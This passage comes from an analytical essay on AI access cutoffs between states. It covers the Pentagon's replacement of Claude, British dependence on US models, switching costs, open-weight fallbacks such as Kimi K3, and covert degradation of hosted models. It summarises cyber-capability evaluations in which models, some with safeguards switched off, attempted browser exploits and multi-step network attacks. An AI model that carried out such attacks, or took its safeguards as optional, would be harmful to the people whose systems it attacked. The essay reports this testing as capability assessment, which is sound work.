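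Selective access can also divide allies. Suppose ten dependent states could build a shared alternative for 1,000, or 100 each. If the provider state restores access to five of them, those five have little reason to pay, and the other five would have to pay 200 each. No government is known to have done this with AI, but Britain's trouble in September may show how it might work. AISI had lost a privilege that few other countries had, so few had a reason to join a protest.

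### Why it may still be too weak

Even if the target fully believes the threat of a partial cutoff, it will not concede more than the 144 it stands to lose. Britain would hardly have rewritten its trade policy to get models to AISI a few weeks earlier. A partial cutoff is better suited to denying a particular use, as SpaceX did with drones, than to winning concessions, because denial works whether or not the target gives in.

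Another weakness of informal limits as threats is that a state can hardly offer to restore access in return for a concession while denying that it controls access. In 2026 the White House said that release decisions belonged to the companies, while Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to widen access. Leaving it unclear who controls access may help both avoid blame.

Tightening in steps also gives the target time to prepare. If the target is already running the substitute from the first worked example, it loses 480 over two years from a later total cutoff instead of 720, so the first step weakens the provider state's strongest threat by a third.

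## Integration and switching costs: AI in the British government and the US military

How much a government loses in a cutoff depends on how deeply it has built the service into its work. The British and US governments provide some evidence about this for AI. The British government has disclosed which models some of its tools use, and in 2026 the US military removed one company's models from its classified networks and installed others.

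### Ten tools out of eleven

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, said in answer to a freedom-of-information request that ten of its eleven AI tools rely on American models. It withheld its continuity plans, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have tested an alternative or would start looking for one only after a cutoff. In August 2026 it commissioned an estimate of what a cutoff would cost, but no result is public.

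The count identifies the suppliers but doesn't measure how much losing their tools would matter. Several of the government's AI tools help with writing and research. Government communicators use one of them to brainstorm, write first drafts and review their work, according to its public record, the Cabinet Office's *Assist*. Another, Parlex, brings the views of members of parliament into policy work and has more than 700 active users. If both stopped working, officials would work more slowly and ministers might be less well briefed, but pensions would still be paid.

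Some tools also get little use. *Redbox*, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a general assistant for jobs such as summarising documents and shortening speeches. The assistant eventually reached about 6,000 users, who started some 150,000 chats, an average of 25 each over its life. The average may hide a few people who used it all day. The government has since retired Redbox, as packaged assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot became available.

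A simple count of tools can also understate dependence, because one tool that checks benefit claims could matter more than ten that draft press releases. To judge how critical a tool is, a government needs to know how many people use it, how soon harm begins after it stops, and whether staff can do the work another way. Departments do not always collect this information. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). The ministry can presumably list its AI contracts, but it would struggle to list the routines that depend on them. The Cabinet Office's estimate will be rough if other departments keep similarly limited records.

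The Next Web (2026) reported that 95 per cent of British public bodies spent money in 2023/24 on hyperscale cloud, which is computing rented from the few companies with the largest data centres. Of £17.7 billion that went to major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to those companies or their resellers. Most of that money presumably paid for storage, databases and websites, so it is a poor measure of dependence on AI. But it matters for switching, because a department that replaced an American model with a French or Chinese one might still run the new model on an American company's servers.

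The founder of GOV.UK, the government's main website, warned in September that Britain risks becoming "dangerously dependent" on a handful of foreign technology companies (Koopman, 2026, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*). On the public evidence, that is a reasonable description of where Britain is heading. It fits the Cabinet Office's current tools less well, because most of them probably save time on work that officials can still do themselves.

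### Why the Pentagon removed Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The US military used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI only in unclassified settings. Anthropic's contract, signed in the summer of 2025, was worth up to $200 million.

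In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which conflicted with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th. President Trump then ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI at once but gave the Pentagon six months, because the technology was already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

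One of the Pentagon's stated reasons was fear of a cutoff, according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, pointed out that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails and parameters. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

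Anthropic also told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. That may well be true, since Claude ran inside secure military networks. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Because the field moves so quickly, even a customer with its own copy of a model depends on the developer for the next version.

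The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, and two courts disagreed about them. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but barred the government from punishing the company more widely for refusing.

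On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, simply because it controls how its product works. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it. A win for Anthropic would probably not bring Claude back, since the Pentagon would still be free to choose its suppliers.

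### How long the replacement took

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the US military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. Claude did more than answer questions in a chat window, since it sat on top of existing software and summarised information, but it had no connection to weapons.

But some of that software was important. Maven, Palantir's system for analyzing intelligence and helping select targets, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Pentagon programmers used Claude Code widely, and developers had built agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to sift through large amounts of data. The military also used Claude in operations against Iran, and sources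 said it continued to do so after the blacklisting.

People close to the work gave very different estimates of how long a replacement would take. In February, sources told Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) that the military might need three months or longer to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks. The Pentagon's AI chief said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving the systems in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The estimates covered different parts of the job:

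| Part of the job | Estimate or order | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Installing another model | "simple" | A source close to Palantir |
| Regaining an equally powerful tool on classified networks | Three months or longer | People familiar with the dispute |
| Removing all Anthropic products | Up to 180 days | Pentagon order of 6 March |
| Certifying a replacement for an existing system | 12 to 18 months | The head of one contractor |

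The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September, just after the deadline, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October, more than a month after the deadline, the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Nobody has explained the delay (Qué!, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026).

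Seven months is much less than the 12 to 18 the contractor estimated. His estimate may have been too high for systems in which only the model was replaced. Or the Pentagon may have shortened its usual checks, in which case faults could appear later.

Some of the delay came from people who expected Claude to return. In March, Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that they could quickly reverse. Expecting a service to return can therefore prolong dependence by slowing work on a substitute, which helps a state that threatens a cutoff.

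### What the change cost, and what a foreign cutoff would add

There is no public figure for the money spent or work lost in the transition. In March some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, and a contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September Michael said the transition had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had a strong reason to praise the result because he had led the fight with Anthropic, but the rival models had also had six months to improve.

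Another official told Vincent that a private Claude subscription did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the limits of the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, rather than to the loss of Claude. GenAI.mil could not reach the official's inbox or run agents, and other software could not connect to it. DW reported that more than 1.3 million personnel had used the platform within five months of its launch, but given these limits, that number is a poor guide to how deeply they have built it into their work.

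Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, regardless of Anthropic's terms, because any supplier might fall behind.

Being the only supplier did not get Anthropic its terms either. In February a Pentagon official had conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). But the Pentagon could expect the gap to close within months, and it cared a great deal about the contract term. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Anthropic's rivals were already negotiating their own terms, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting.

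A country that another state cut off would be much worse placed. The Pentagon chose the date itself, and it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it looked for a replacement. Take again a service worth 100 a month, with manual work worth 40 as the only fallback, and suppose a replacement takes seven months. A user who keeps the old service until the new one is ready loses little beyond the switching cost. A user who loses it on the first day loses 60 a month for seven months, or 420, and pays the switching cost as well. (The second user would also have more reason to hurry, and no staff would be holding out for the old tool.)

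The Pentagon also replaced one American company with three others. If the US government ordered all American AI companies to stop serving Britain, the British government could not switch to another American company. It would need an older, open-weight or non-American model, and its loss would depend largely on the quality of that model.

### Cheap to connect, expensive to trust

The claims that swapping models is simple and that replacing Claude takes many months can both be true. Connecting a program to a different AI model is easy compared with most changes of software. The program sends and receives text, and the main providers use similar request formats, so a programmer often has to change little more than an address, an access key and a model name. The instructions are in ordinary language, which every large model can read. Redbox let civil servants switch between models themselves.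 By contrast, the developers who followed Huawei away from Android had to rewrite their apps.

Finding out whether the new model does the job well enough takes longer. Two models can give different answers to the same instruction, and a tester has to check many answers to find rare errors. If a model fails once in 100 tries on average, the chance that it passes 300 tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A tester needs roughly 300 successes without a failure to be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1 per cent. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, 3,000 tests of a single task take 500 hours. An office that only wants better first drafts can skip most of this testing, because somebody reads every draft anyway.

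Agents make the problem worse, because small differences build up over many steps. If a developer has adjusted an agent's instructions until Claude gets each of 20 steps right 99 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). If another model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time with the same instructions, the success rate falls to 54 per cent. The new model may do worse only because the instructions were tuned to Claude, and after a few weeks of adjustment it might do better than Claude did. Pentagon developers presumably meant this when they complained that they would lose their agents if they changed models.

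Government security rules add further delay because a new model must pass reviews before it can run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months." This delay depends more on the institution than on the technology, so a government can shorten it in a crisis if it accepts more risk.

Stored context also makes switching harder, because an assistant becomes more useful as it builds up past conversations, saved instructions and indexed documents. A customer that keeps these on its own systems can give them to another model. If the provider holds the only copy, the customer may lose the records as well as the model in a sudden cutoff. An orderly transition like the Pentagon's leaves time to copy them.

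Staff habits are the hardest switching cost to measure. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers to check, and those who built the most elaborate workflows have the most to relearn. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones.

Much of the work of switching comes with the first switch. An organisation that has written its tests, cleared several suppliers and kept control of its records can change models again fairly easily. The Pentagon has now done most of that work. Britain could do the same, but to protect itself against the US government as well as against one company, it would have to run the same tests and security reviews on at least one model that the US government cannot withdraw.

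### What people can do after the AI is gone

The last fallback is to do the work without AI, as some Pentagon staff did with Excel. How well that works depends on whether people still have the skills to do it. Several studies have measured what happens when AI is taken away, but most lasted weeks or months.

Italy became an early national test when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, after the country's data protection authority acted against the company over privacy at the end of March 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, to compare the daily output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. In their first paper, which covered more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. They also found that more people used tools to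 bypass the block.

The early figure should be treated with caution. In a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither version can show much about lost skill, because ChatGPT had existed for only four months and hardly anyone can have forgotten how to program in that time. Italian programmers could also still use other AI tools. The study is better evidence of how quickly people work around the loss of one new service.

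Ordinary outages provide similar tests on a smaller scale. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some investors had come to rely on it. But investors who expect the service back within hours may wait for it, so the fall in trading does not show whether they could have done the analysis alone.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from Polish hospitals. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done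 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six percentage points within three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study was observational and other things changed too. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. Loss of skill alone does not readily explain that, but a different mix of patients or a heavier workload might. The study gives good reason to test for deskilling among experienced professionals, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

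Randomised trials give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In a 2026 trial by the Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one.

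These students and programmers learned less of a new skill, rather than losing one they already had. Over many years, that kind of effect may matter more to a government than lost skills. The Pentagon's analysts could go back to Excel in 2026 partly because Claude had been on their classified networks for less than two years, and many of them had done the job before it arrived. An analyst who joins in 2030 may never have done the job without AI.

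## Fallback: older and open-weight models

People who lose an AI provider may be able to use another model instead of going straight back to working by hand. If they have downloaded a model's parameters, or weights, they can still use it after a cutoff, whereas nobody can store a satellite signal or a place in a payment network. How much this helps depends on how good the model is and whether they have the machines to run it.

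### Who controls the other model?

The easiest fallback is an older model from the same provider. Users keep their accounts, stored files and most of their instructions, as people who moved from Fable to Opus did in June 2026. But a government can withdraw both models with the same order.

A rival's hosted model protects users who lose access to one company's model, but not against a US government order if the rival is also American. A provider elsewhere, such as Mistral in France or Moonshot AI in China, is harder for Washington to stop but may not have enough computing power for everyone. Yicai, the Chinese business site that carried 吕 (2026), *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026 because it was short of computing power. Moonshot had announced its Kimi K3 model three days earlier, so the shortage came from ordinary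 demand after a popular release. If an American order sent Europe's banks and ministries to the same few companies in one week, the shortage would presumably be much worse. A ministry that used Moonshot's own servers would also be sending its documents to China, and Beijing could then cut it off.

Users who run open weights on their own machines avoid both problems. They also have more help than Huawei had when it was left with Android's open core, because much of the surrounding software is free. vLLM, a free program for running models on servers, supported K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). The cloud company Lambda explains how to connect a privately run copy of K3 to Claude Code, so programmers can switch models and keep a familiar tool. They still have to test the new model on their own work, which was a slow part of the Pentagon's change.

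### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models trail proprietary ones. He compares the date of an open model's score on an index of many tests with the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

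The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will until somebody publishes a better open model, so an average is more useful than any one day's figure. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, using its own index.

The gap also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by about four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten when they were private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or the questions can end up in its training data, so the private tests are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. Open models also look weaker in real use. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports a ranking drawn from more than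 17,500 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models but 13th overall.

Open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

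### What British and American testers found in Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and acknowledges in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A week later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a study of how well K3 could attack computers, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

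In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none. On a score that also gives credit for partial progress, K3 got 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model in cybersecurity.

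The other test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The models started with access to the network and had to complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got through 17 steps on average, while the most capable American models got through 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models.

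The network was easier than a real one, since nobody was defending it and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, and most foreign customers never get that kind of access. If a French security team had an ordinary Fable account, its hacking requests would have gone to the weaker Opus 4.8, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The team would therefore have lost less by falling back on K3 than one would expect from the scores. An organisation using Mythos would have lost more than the team.

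### Why a gap in months says little about lost value

The network test shows how much the size of a gap depends on what one counts. K3 completed 60 per cent as many steps as the best models but only about 15 per cent as many full attacks. A bank that wants to know whether an intruder could reach its payment system needs a model that can complete the full attack, and it might learn very little from 17 steps. For an office that summarises letters, a model from three or even twelve months ago may do just as well as the newest.

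The newsletter Interconnects describes a similar split in the wider market. Once an open model can do a task, the task becomes very cheap, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A country relying on the fallback would therefore keep nearly all its old uses and lose mainly the newest ones, which may be a small share of its total use but a large share of the value.

A given lag also costs more when progress is faster. Suppose the value of the best model doubles every *d* months and the fallback is *m* months behind. The fallback is then worth 2^(−*m*/*d*) of the best model:

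| Lag of the fallback | Value doubles every 12 months | Value doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 50% |
| 6 months | 71% | 25% |

If the best model is worth 100 a month, a user who falls back on a model three months older loses 16 a month in the slower case and 50 in the faster one. Nobody has measured how quickly the value of AI models doubles, and the rate surely differs between tasks.

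The measured gap between K3.1 Pro and the best closed models widened soon after its launch. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that the model had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three points below the leader. By 4 December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the best closed models 11 to 12 points ahead. Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, which may explain part of the difference, but newer closed models had also come out. A government still relying on an October assessment of its fallback would have been too optimistic by late December.

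### What it takes to run one copy

K3 and K3.1 Pro have about 2.8 trillion parameters each. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them would barely hold the weights. K3's actual files total 1.56 terabytes, presumably because Moonshot stores some parts more precisely, so they need twelve chips. K3 uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, but the set changes from token to token, so all of the parameters have to stay in memory.

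Chips usually come in machines of eight, which makes 16 the practical minimum with H200s. One user reported on Moonshot AI's page for K3 that they got the model running on 16, after an attempt with vLLM failed because of a memory fault. The weights took up 103 gigabytes of memory on each chip, leaving room for about 309,000 tokens of work in progress, shared among all users, although K3 can in principle handle a million tokens in a single task. Newer chips have more memory, and eight of Nvidia's B300s can barely hold the model, according to vLLM.

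How many people one set of chips can serve depends heavily on what they are doing. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* gives results for agents, which have to keep long documents and earlier steps in memory, while the other tests used simpler requests:

| Chips | Load in the test | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H200 | 54 requests at once, about 3 tokens a second each | User on Moonshot AI's page |
| 16 B200 | 32 requests at once, about 9 tokens a second each | Lambda |
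| 32 H200 | 4 agent sessions at once | NVIDIA |
| 16 GB300 | 24 to 36 agent sessions at once | NVIDIA |

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so three tokens a second is slower than most people read. Operators can make the model faster for each user, but according to vLLM, this reduces the total work the chips can do.

A ministry or a large company can afford to run one copy of K3. The cloud company Hyperstack deployed it on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year if it ran all the time.

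### What it takes to serve a government

Suppose a government has 500,000 office staff, and one in twenty has an agent running at any moment. It needs capacity for 25,000 simultaneous sessions. At 24 to 36 sessions for every 16 GB300s, that takes about 11,000 to 17,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion and its power supply at 130–180 megawatts. At the same rates, the government's chips would cost about $330 million to $830 million and need 14 to 30 megawatts.

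These figures could easily be too high or too low. A government that used AI only to draft letters would need far fewer chips, and one whose staff all had agents running constantly would need twenty times as many. Large installations can also share the work more efficiently than a single set of 16 chips. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 linked chips for this reason, according to 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis：Kimi K3将需要更多的GPU、HBM、DRAM和网络* (2026). But the government would also need spare machines for busy hours and breakdowns, a backup site, and engineers to run the system.

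A cheaper plan is to protect only the work that can't stop. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open or licensed models for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost a country between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far less than the cost of training a frontier model, and it seems the better use of the money for most governments.

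The machines have to be in place before the cutoff. NVIDIA says that downloading K3 can take several hours, and the user with 16 H200s needed 13 minutes to start it, but getting power and cooling for a new data centre can take years. Renting chips is quicker, but if their owner is an American cloud company, the United States could order it to close that account too. A government that has saved the weights but has nowhere to run them can't do much with them in the first months, when the loss is usually greatest.

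### China as a test

Chinese users have lived with American AI cutoffs longer than anyone else. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers that from 9 July it would block access to its API from unsupported places, including mainland China. Chinese AI companies quickly offered those developers free use of their own models and help with switching. The cutoff was incomplete because Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to business customers in China through its cloud. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and banned majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

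Chinese developers were closer to the frontier after OpenAI's block than before it. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, about half a year after the block. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. They narrowed the gap despite American controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022.

The cutoffs may even have brought them customers, much as patriotic buying did for Huawei. But this is weak evidence about what would happen elsewhere. OpenAI had never officially offered ChatGPT in China, so few organisations there can have built their work around it. China also already had several strong AI companies, and Beijing largely keeps foreign chatbots out of the home market.

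Some Chinese users also got around the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that limits based on nationality are hard to enforce for individual accounts. American companies have accused Chinese ones of distillation, or training models on the outputs of American models. If distillation explains part of China's progress, a tighter cutoff might have slowed it. Nobody seems to have measured what ordinary Chinese businesses lost while local models were catching up.

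Few countries have an AI developer like Moonshot, but any of them can download its models. The models China uses in place of American AI have therefore become the main fallback for other countries too.

### Where the fallback is weak

A downloaded model keeps working but doesn't improve. If a model is three months behind on the day of a cutoff and nobody publishes a better one, it will be 27 months behind two years later. If value doubles every twelve months, it would then be worth about a fifth as much as the best model. It would still draft letters as well as it did on the first day, so for such work the user would miss only the improvements that other countries get. But attackers may have newer models, so a network defence that was good enough in the first year can fail in the third.

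A model's owner can slow this ageing by training the model further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, which raised its score on one of the company's coding tests from 56 to 61 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open model to a national language or field costs single-digit millions of dollars. Matching Moonshot's wider improvements would take far more computing power and skill, but several countries could share that work.

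Developers can also decide which abilities to leave out of an open model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot removed security-related data from the model's training before publishing the weights. An earlier version trained with that data solved 90.5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 81.0 per cent for the published version. Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to advance what attackers can do, and that proprietary models at least three months old were still better. Some of the lag in cybersecurity may therefore be deliberate, in which case it won't necessarily disappear as Chinese developers improve.

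The best open models come from China, and the best American one is about twice as far behind the frontier. Beijing could stop further releases, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Moonshot could also keep its next model private and charge for it. Neither step would affect copies that people already have.

Washington might also press a dependent state not to use Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on these models, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials to defend continued access. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others also published a statement in favour of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly argued the opposite. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that both a dependent state's American provider and its fallback could be subject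 to American decisions. They advise governments to keep copies of the weights and the machines to run them. The copies would cost less than the machines, since K3's files fit on a single large disk.

Chip controls could weaken the fallback more slowly. They limit the computing power Chinese developers have for training new models and serving customers, but they don't affect existing models. Moonshot ran short of computing power in July, although a surge of new users would have strained any company. Chinese chips may gradually ease the problem. Huawei's Ascend 950 system links 64 chips, the number Moonshot recommends for serving K3.

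### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe four scenarios that differ in how fast the frontier moves and in the size of the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. In the scenario they call Chokepoint World, progress is fast, the gap is large, and they expect sharp restrictions on access. A few companies build systems that others can't copy, learn to prevent distillation, and benefit from an American lead in chips.

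The names of the other scenarios suggest how they would work. In Tiered Access, the gap is large but progress is slower, so a country shut out of the top tier would have more time to catch up. In Transform or Die, progress is fast but good alternatives are widely available, and countries fall behind mainly by failing to use them. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and the gap is small, so a provider state would have the least leverage, at least over countries that have their own machines.

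The two variables are linked. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that if progress comes from ever more computing power, it may both be fast and favour the leading country. The world can also move from one scenario to another. In late 2026 progress is fast, and the gap of three or four months on general tests is small enough that open models are a real fallback for most office work. In cybersecurity the gap seems larger, and the June order and the trusted-partner lists already look like the start of Chokepoint World.

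Because nobody knows which scenario will occur, Winter-Levy and colleagues look for strategies that would work in several. Their preferred strategy is for a country to control something that frontier AI developers need, as Taiwan does with chipmaking, so that the United States would be reluctant to cut that country off. They expect this to help in almost every scenario, and to help most in those where AI poses the greatest risks to countries without their own frontier models.

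## Covert degradation: could a customer tell?

A downloaded model stays as good as it was on the first day, but a provider can change a hosted model at any time without telling its customers. A provider state could therefore leave every account open but have the provider give one country worse answers. An official there would still get a fluent reply, with no sign that a better one had been available.

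### Four causes of the same complaint

A customer who thinks a model has got worse may be right for any of these reasons:

| Cause | What happens | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental fault | A bug lowers quality, perhaps without the provider noticing | Claude in August 2025 |
| Undisclosed cost-saving | A seller bills for one model and runs a cheaper one | Some unofficial resellers, on strong but indirect evidence |
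| Disclosed rerouting | The provider openly sends some requests to a weaker model | Fable 5 passing hacking questions to Opus 4.8 |
| Deliberate harm to a target | The provider secretly worsens the service for a chosen customer or country | None documented |

A seller that secretly degrades its service to save money also does so deliberately, but it doesn't care which customers are affected. Disclosure does not always reach the person who needs it. Fable notified its user when it switched models, but if a program sent the request, the official who reads the finished report may never see the notice.

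None of the audits and incident reports described below documents a state getting an AI provider to secretly worsen its service for a foreign target. In the American cutoffs that Chavez describes, everyone affected could see that they had lost something. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because a well-hidden case would leave no public record.

The encryption that American companies exported in the 1990s is a partial precedent for covert degradation. The US government classified strong encryption as a munition, and companies either left foreign markets or sold deliberately weakened products there, as Yasmine Abdillahi recalls in a 2026 essay for the Atlantic Council. Foreign customers got a worse product because of where they lived, but the rules were public, and a buyer could look up the length of a product's key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Export versions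 of web browsers typically used 40-bit keys, while American versions used 128-bit ones. A 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values (2⁴⁰), few enough for a determined attacker to try them all even in the 1990s.

Because customers knew what they were missing, they could look elsewhere. Abdillahi credits the end of the controls to open-source alternatives, European pressure and commercial demand, and warns that a future export regime could again keep full capability at home and send a weaker version abroad. Announcing such a regime for AI would amount to a partial cutoff. If Washington kept it secret, foreign customers would have to measure the weakness themselves, without any equivalent of key length to check.

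### The Claude faults of 2025

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's status notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, one bug affected Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic had already reported a problem with Opus 4 and 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours.

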